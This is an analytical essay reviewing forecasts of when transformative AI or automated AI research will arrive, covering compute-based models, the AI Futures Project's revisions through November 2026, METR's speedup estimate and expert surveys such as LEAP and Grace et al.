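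The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the theory. OpenAI's research compute followed roughly the same trend through 2025, so growth in the time horizon should not have sped up much. The speedup might have been a one-off gain from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which case the older pace could return. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts much faster progress. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a person years or decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs little originality. If AI can do years-long tasks when the results are easy to check but lags far behind on other work, a single date for "one-month tasks" no longer has a clear meaning.

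### What the calculation leaves out

Because experiment compute is the only research input in the model, adding human or AI researchers does not speed up progress. This rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI methods faster and faster without growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues say they made this assumption partly for simplicity, and that their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

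They also tested a version with human researchers as a second input. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small mainly because human staff grow slowly compared with compute, even though the estimate they used gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, effective labour might grow many times faster than OpenAI's staff has, and in the same equation it could make up for much of the lost compute.

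In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* extrapolated a 170-day doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, and projected that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80 percent success in about four years. The author expected compute growth to start slowing near the end of that period, and thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially at the same level of ability. Faster research could then offset some of the effect of slower compute growth. This speedup may already have begun, since Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. If that is roughly right, research labour matters more than it does in the main version of the slowdown model.

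### Why the chance per year can fall

A slowdown in compute growth changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. A forecaster who doesn't know the compute requirement might give each order of magnitude an 8 percent chance of containing it. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the probability that transformative AI has arrived rises by 4 percentage points a year. If growth falls to an eighth of an order of magnitude a year, that probability rises by only 1 point a year. It rises more slowly because labs take longer to reach each possible requirement, even though the forecaster's view of how hard the problem is hasn't changed.

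Cotra's 2022 probabilities follow this pattern, rising by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by 1 point a year over the next ten years. The rise has to slow somewhat as the remaining probability shrinks, but that explains little of the drop. Her figures imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, it has a 23 percent chance of arriving in the next four years, or about 6 percent a year. If it has not arrived by 2040, the chance is 20 percent over the next ten years, or about 2 percent a year.

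Several readers of Cotra's update thought the drop was too steep. One expected that if 2040 came without transformative AI, he would put the chance of it arriving in the following decade much higher than 20 percent. He accepted that growth in spending must slow at some point, but said Cotra would have to be quite sure it slows right around 2040 to get such a sharp drop. If the slowdown might just as well begin in 2035 or 2045, he argued, the yearly chance should decline gradually. Cotra replied that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but that a short period of high yearly chances followed by a longer period of lower ones wasn't necessarily a bad sign.

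The growth rates in Cotra's 2020 model give the critics some support. Until spending reaches its cap, bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. After the cap, spending adds almost nothing, but the other two still add about 0.25. Growth therefore falls by a little over a third, while her yearly chance of transformative AI falls by nearly three-quarters. Slower spending might also slow research on chips and algorithms, or labs might already have passed the most likely compute requirements by 2040, and either could explain the larger fall in her yearly chance. Cotra called the numbers rough, and the drop at 2040 is probably sharper than she had reason to make it.

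### Erdil's case for a wait of decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-developed argument for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His median forecast for AI that can do all remote work was about 20 years away, or around 2045, and he gave a 30 percent chance that it would arrive within ten years. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues, he was forecasting an economic change, and his argument draws on the cost of running AI as well as developing it.

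Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company with Erdil, explained the part about development to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years, and AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three: first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning. Besiroglu thought that perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before AI took up a substantial share of world output. At the same rate, that would bring about one more major ability. He could name several that remote work might still require, such as staying coherent over a very long task, acting independently and making full use of images and sound. Three past abilities are a very small sample, and dividing them up differently would give a different rate. But the argument shows how someone could be impressed by recent progress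 and still expect a long wait, if that progress used up most of the available compute growth.

Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot or a reasoning model had taken only about 1 percent more compute, and asked why independent action should take more than that. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because the final small step relied on huge text collections, large clusters and efficient models that nobody had in 2015.

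Erdil bases his argument about running costs on a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. People have evolved over a very long time to be good at ordinary things like moving around and coping with changing circumstances, but have had very little time to evolve skill at arithmetic. Machines therefore tend to have an enormous advantage at arithmetic and a small one at ordinary work. On Erdil's figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more ordinary work, until an AI worker needed at least as much computation as the human brain it replaced.

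At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that equals only about four million people. If the price of computation keeps falling at the usual rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, the total will reach about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, or ten times that of all human brains. Erdil took this as a natural point for AI's work to become more economically important than people's. He also noted that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip in use, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become far better.

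Erdil made an independent estimate by extrapolating Nvidia's revenue until it matched the wages paid for remote work worldwide, which he put at about $20 trillion a year. Revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year. It would take centuries if revenue kept growing by the same number of dollars each year, as it had since early 2023. He chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with every doubling. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

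The exact size of the slowdown matters more than Erdil suggests. He claimed that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a wait of decades, whether or not the figure is exactly 30 percent. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. The wait is seven years with no slowdown, 12 years if growth falls by 15 percent at each doubling, and 26 years if it falls by 30 percent. The $20 trillion threshold is also high, because AI could do the same work for much less than people charge, and Nvidia would receive only part of what employers pay for it. A threshold of $2 trillion would remove more than three of the seven doublings, and on his path those are the last and slowest.

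His case also depends on software progress not making up for slower growth in compute. Erdil argued that a researcher's job is messier than coding benchmarks suggest, so AI won't automate it much sooner than other remote work. He also argued that experiments need compute, and that many important innovations seem to work only at large scale, where testing is expensive. He conceded that these arguments "are not very strong". He gave about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled.

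### How Erdil's date has moved

Erdil has repeatedly revised his forecast, each time to an earlier date. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, his median for AI able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, while Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was four. In early 2025, on an Epoch AI podcast with Barnett, he gave 30 years for a similar milestone. In an essay a few weeks later, he gave 20. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. His date therefore moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years, and the last milestone may be the most demanding if "full automation" includes physical work.

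He told Barnett that the most informative evidence was revenue. In 2023 he thought leading labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, but by early 2025 that looked likely by 2028 or 2029. Growth had slowed less than he expected as the companies got bigger. This also counts against the 2025 essay, because its median forecast is 20 years rather than eight only because it expects revenue growth to slow.

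AI has also come closer to passing a test of general ability. In 2025 Erdil said AI still seemed very far from picking up an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam and playing it. Besiroglu told Patel that seeing AI finish such a game would change his mind substantially. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027, but his median forecast for full automation is still 2040. He says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is now about software-only acceleration. He gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

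## The view that automated research will bring AI sooner

Erdil and Kokotajlo give different odds for software-only acceleration because they disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Neither Cotra's 2020 model nor the main calculation by Whitfill and colleagues allows for AI that improves AI. If a lab could run thousands of copies of a capable model as researchers, the copies might find better methods much faster than the lab's staff. Each better method would give the lab a more capable model to continue the work. Effective compute would then grow faster than the supply of chips, and a date calculated from past growth in compute would be too late.

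AI could start to speed up AI research long before it could do all of it. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the work AI can do at each level of ability and how much the remaining work delays the rest.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Tom Davidson modeled this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's assumptions that some amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods and that better algorithms reduce that amount. His milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, including the thinking that goes into a plumber's job. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks now. The milestone describes what AI could do, so AI might reach it before the economy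 changes.

Davidson's best guess is that an AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. He estimates that a weaker AI, which could readily automate only 20 percent of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would require 10³² FLOP, four orders of magnitude less. About half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion pays for labour, so the weaker AI would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

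He had little evidence for the size of this gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might span the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Studies of human brain size and intelligence suggest about two, if one extrapolates "heroically", as he puts it, from brains that differ in size by a few percent to brains that differ tenfold. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

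The feedback comes from a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over half the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the other half and get through it twice as fast. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, which helps further until the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. With Davidson's guess about how tight that bottleneck is, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by an amount between these two limits:

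1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

Automating 20 percent of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating 50 percent by 2 to 8, and automating 75 percent by 4 to 64. Davidson applies the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms. The gain fades somewhat over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and neither people nor AI can substitute for it completely, so a shortage of chips can still hold back research that AI has otherwise automated.

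At each step of a simulation, the model uses the effective compute of the largest training run to calculate how many tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much this speeds up research and economic growth, and how much the extra research and money increase effective compute by the next step. Crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human effort alone, but about five with AI doing a growing share of the work.

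Davidson's best-guess settings give 2044, while Cotra's method gives 2050 for a similar compute requirement. Across 10,000 runs with varied settings, the median is 2043. Davidson estimates that, compared with Cotra's method, help from AI that can't yet do everything brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in spending by about two, while other features of his model push it back. Developers can get more out of a smaller model by running it for longer, and including this brings his best guess forward by about five years. That may be why *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, gives 2040 as the model's original date. According to the post, newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

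If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap between that amount and the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks makes full automation arrive sooner, because partly capable AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. Someone who thinks full automation will be extremely hard could therefore still expect it fairly soon if they also think AI will be useful to researchers long before then. But Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, so it is hard to tell how close AI is to full automation. He also leaves out the data and practice environments that training requires, as well as most delays in putting AI to use.

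### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps effective compute and the research feedback but drops the comparison with the brain. The project's forecasters thought that by 2025, AI's measured performance on programming tasks gave them better evidence about the compute requirement.

Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. To estimate when this will arrive, the forecasters extend METR's time horizon trend and guess how long a task such an AI must be able to complete. They then adjust the trend in three ways. Limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy may slow growth in compute and staff, which would slow the trend. AI assistance would speed it up. The forecasters also expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the one before, because they think AI will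 eventually outperform people at tasks of any length.

The second stage is about "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An Automated Coder lets a lab set up experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The stage will be short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, and long if the lab has too few chips to test all the code it can produce.

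In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. This stage covers its progress to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and then to superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at virtually everything. The speed depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as research advances and how quickly AI gets better at finding them. If AI's improvement is the faster of the two, each doubling of its contribution to research takes less time than the last, even with no additional chips. With Lifland's settings, this happens through better judgment alone in 38 percent of simulations. In his median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, so better judgment alone would not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stops and further progress has to wait for more compute.

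Compute therefore affects every stage. It sets the size of training runs and the number of experiments, and automated researchers need chips to run on. In August 2026, the group began to account for the time a lab spends on a training run before it can benefit from a new method, which made the third stage slower. But unlike Whitfill and colleagues, they count research labour as well as experiment compute, so a growing supply of AI labour can offset part of a slowdown in chips. In most of their simulations, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards general AI.

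### What was wrong with the AI 2027 model

The group had published a simpler model with AI 2027 in April 2025. It forecast when a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, would arrive. With every setting at its median, one version gave January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially.

In 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique that questioned, among other things, the case for the steeper curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 40 months. The forecast then can't be later than that, however long the tasks a superhuman coder must handle. The assumption about the curve would largely determine the date, and the evidence about today's AI would matter much less.

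The forecasters dropped one of their arguments for the steeper curve and admitted that a graph they had posted on social media was not typical of the model's results. They also agreed that one of their benchmarks perhaps did not belong in the model, and they awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But they kept the steeper curve because they still expect AI to surpass people at every task length. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, but not necessarily before coding is automated. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that a plain exponential would move his model's date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if the time horizon continued to double every four months.

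The group found larger errors when they rebuilt the model. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research effort, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely, although ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help before it could automate coding, partly because of a bug. With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two years of the delay to these corrections and one year to revised settings, mostly for the time horizon trend. Another year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the last from including experiment compute, which the old model left out. Compute accounts for one to two years of the delay, even in a forecast based mostly on software.

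### The forecasts of April and August 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo took his model's date for an Automated Coder, 2029, and added a year for caution. Lifland moved his model's date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. By April 2026 both had moved their medians more than a year earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that programming agents had improved faster than its forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also required an Automated Coder to succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take a person three years, but reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

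Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the group's scenario and found that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 places within one year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected the step to take longer than this, because growth in training compute and staff was likely to slow. They later raised their estimate of the pace to 75 percent.

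In August, Lifland and colleagues gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers than to the time horizon. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speedup for an Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the speedup minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model allows for progress to speed up along the way, and Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

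Today's speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speedup in a survey in April 2026, but a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Kokotajlo chose a figure in between. With the other two estimates unchanged, the simple formula gives about September 2027 for a fourfold speedup and about May 2029 for a speedup of 1.2 times.

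Extrapolating revenue and the time horizon gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

Their own forecasts were still far apart. For each of the three, Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which he gave an Automated Coder a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having arrived:

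| Forecaster | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three broadly agree about how soon it could happen, but their late dates are decades apart. Lifland and Halstead leave much more room for obstacles that the model doesn't include.

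The August forecasts also added the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed none, so the earlier medians may not be fully comparable with each other.

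### The move to 2027

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues used this estimate in November 2026 to infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given under a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They had judged in August that the world was moving more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario, but in November they calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of it.

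They responded with several forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, all assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
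| Extend the rise in research speedup per point of AI ability on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Davidson, assuming software-only acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its settings. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no speedup from further automation. The methods based on staff reports and on Anthropic's automation levels also leave out further automation, so their dates might be too late if the recent trends are real.

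The last method includes that feedback, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. The other reason is that in a typical simulation with a 1.7-fold speedup, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew faster than that in most simulations that met the first requirement.

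I would expect a filter like this to be fragile; even in Kokotajlo's version it relies on a small minority of simulations.

If the speedup has a cause that the model leaves out, the surviving simulations match it for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for 2027 deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues examined their model's settings and structure to find out why it had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecast, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, draws on all the methods. Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

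### Objections to the 2027 forecasts

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, because the published version of their report omits it, along with their reasons for crediting AI with the speedup (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report. She still considers the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Lifland and colleagues present their inference as conditional on METR being right, but their forecast gives METR's judgment more weight than any other evidence.

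Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR is right. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so doubling the overall rate of progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace requires a larger speedup in labour, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to this estimate.

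In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such figures implausible, although he had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which employees responded with emoji. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. The 98 percent figure follows if research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because making each one seven times as fast would then raise output as much as employing 49 times as many.

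When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median respondent was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company, so it doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic. But it suggests that people give much lower answers when asked what they would sacrifice. Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too optimistic. The case for 2027 would remain without them, though, because the method that relies on them most directly gives the latest date in the table.

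Tadepalli's other explanation for the speedup is compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. He calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI helped no more than before. He expects experiment compute to explain roughly as much of the speedup as AI labour does. If he is right, part of the apparent effect of automation depends on a supply of chips that may not keep growing so fast.

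Evidence from other companies also looks less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. This gap is a serious problem for any forecast that treats benchmark time horizons as a measure of real research ability. It is a smaller problem for the November forecasts, which rely mainly on the pace of research.

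The forecasters' revisions are another reason for doubt. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027 and gave the latest dates in it, records that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, towards its own date of 2032. They then moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026. The AI Futures Project opened its April update by reminding readers that it had promised to update in both directions. The 2025 delay came mostly from repairing the model, while the 2026 changes came mostly from new evidence. Forecasters should change their dates when they find errors or see surprising results. But when a group gives an event less than a 4 percent chance and concludes within three months that it has happened, either its distribution was too narrow or it has accepted the new estimate too readily.

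Mowshowitz suspects that many people should have moved their forecasts earlier months before METR's report, and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He thinks small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically, and that past measurements are too noisy to determine the rate of acceleration.

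Even a correct forecast for automated AI research would leave the date of transformative AI uncertain. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while many people who expect a long wait think the difficulty lies in the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step may require data from fields where results are slow to arrive or hard to judge, and a faster AI researcher can't necessarily produce such data. Lifland and colleagues expect the step to be short, but their model converts ability in AI research into general ability only very roughly, as they acknowledged when they published it. The speedup at Anthropic doesn't directly test that conversion.

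## Mid-century dates reached without a model of compute

Compute-based forecasts tend to leave out other obstacles besides slow data collection. Regulators can delay a system that works. Laying cables and nursing patients require physical work as well as intelligence. Employers may take decades to reorganise around a technology after it becomes available. Many people who expect transformative AI around the middle of the century have never estimated how much compute it would require. Some rely on surveys of hundreds of experts, hoping that the experts will account for obstacles that nobody knows how to model. Others start from how long people usually take to achieve something this ambitious.

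Surveys produced dates near 2050 before Cotra's model existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

### Why a forecaster might set compute aside

A forecast based on the cost of generating electricity would have predicted electric factories much too early. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

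Someone who expects AI to follow the course of earlier technologies has a reason to add decades to the year in which a lab can afford the training run. A compute model contains only the obstacles its author thought of, whereas historical delays include causes that nobody listed in advance. This approach is weak because the length of the delay depends on the precedent, and nobody has a rule for deciding which precedent AI resembles more. Electricity took about 40 years after the first power stations to supply half of factory power, while the personal computer took about 20 to spread to most jobs.

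AI researchers don't think that past progress came from compute alone either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding, training data or researchers' effort. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most, though not much more than halving the other inputs. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. The evidence is weak because suspiciously many respondents answered that the change would have prevented either none of the progress or all of it, and they may have misunderstood the question.

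The case for a later date is strongest for forecasts of economic change, but the best-known surveys cover something narrower. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes only non-physical work, and it requires the system to be on sale but not to be widely used. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Slow adoption and clumsy robots therefore can't justify the institute's 2050 date, though they could justify a later date for a transformed economy. Regulation or a lack of data could still justify the 2050 date, since either might keep a capable system from existing or from reaching the market.

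### The 2026 expert panel

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since the summer of 2025. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel that autumn included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than half of the experts therefore came from computer science or industry. Another 58 panelists were superforecasters, a title earned by forecasting geopolitical events unusually well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts in the first three surveys spent a median of 44 minutes on each questionnaire, which is hardly long enough to build a model.

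The panel made its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the institute published them in June. The milestone was a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times their cost. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Then, assuming that this would happen, they forecast the year.

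The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80 percent. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the headline date earlier. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chance for 2050 is then only 40 percent. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would pass 50 percent in about 2057 or 2058. This estimate treats the median answers to separate questions as one person's opinion, which is only roughly right.

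The wording is also a problem. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the milestone as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different test from beating the 90th percentile in every occupation. Panelists were also forecasting what other panelists would agree on. The institute had already misread a question of this general type once. After it published *Introducing LEAP*, critics including titotal pointed out that it had misreported the answers, and it revised its report.

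Another set of answers from the same survey fits a mid-century date less well. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which places electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of level 9 and an 11 percent chance of level 10, or a 35 percent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture did, which is about what "transformative" means. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. Averages and medians don't compare exactly, and AI could change the world without beating strong professionals in every desk job. But the impact question is probably the better guide to the panel's view on transformative AI, and it suggests a somewhat earlier date than the AGI question.

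### How wording moved a date by 69 years

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked in two ways when machines would surpass people at everything. In one version, 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people forecast "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

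An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the forecast for automating all occupations should be about the same as the forecast for all tasks, or earlier. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know what causes it. The two questions differed in some details. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have had robots in mind for occupations but not for tasks, or ignored the instruction about adoption. The jobs they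 most often named as likely to be automated last were in computing and mathematics, which seems surprising after 2026.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the other half received numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. The first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight because nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts.

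The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine thousands of answers into one curve. For each year, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities that their respondents' answers implied. Adamczewski's reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), took the median instead and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, which gave an even-odds date of 2073. He found that opinion about occupations was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of researchers gave full automation almost no chance and another thought it nearly certain, so an average describes a view that few of them held.

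Using the median instead of the average changed the result a great deal, but Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better, so 2073 is not a correction of 2047. He advised people to stop quoting a single year. In his summary, the median expert gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That summary still leaves out much of the disagreement among the researchers, a quarter of whom put the chance by 2048 below 1 percent, while another quarter put it above 60 percent.

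The researchers' answers changed with the wording of the question, so they evidently had no definite date in mind, and most of them probably worked one out on the spot. The three-year gap between the panel's experts and its superforecasters is therefore too small to interpret, and the experts' exact match with Cotra's original 2050 also means little. Such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

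Changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates themselves because the question wording stays the same. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. The date for full automation, the other version of the question, also moved sharply earlier over that year, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

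### Estimating the chance from past failures

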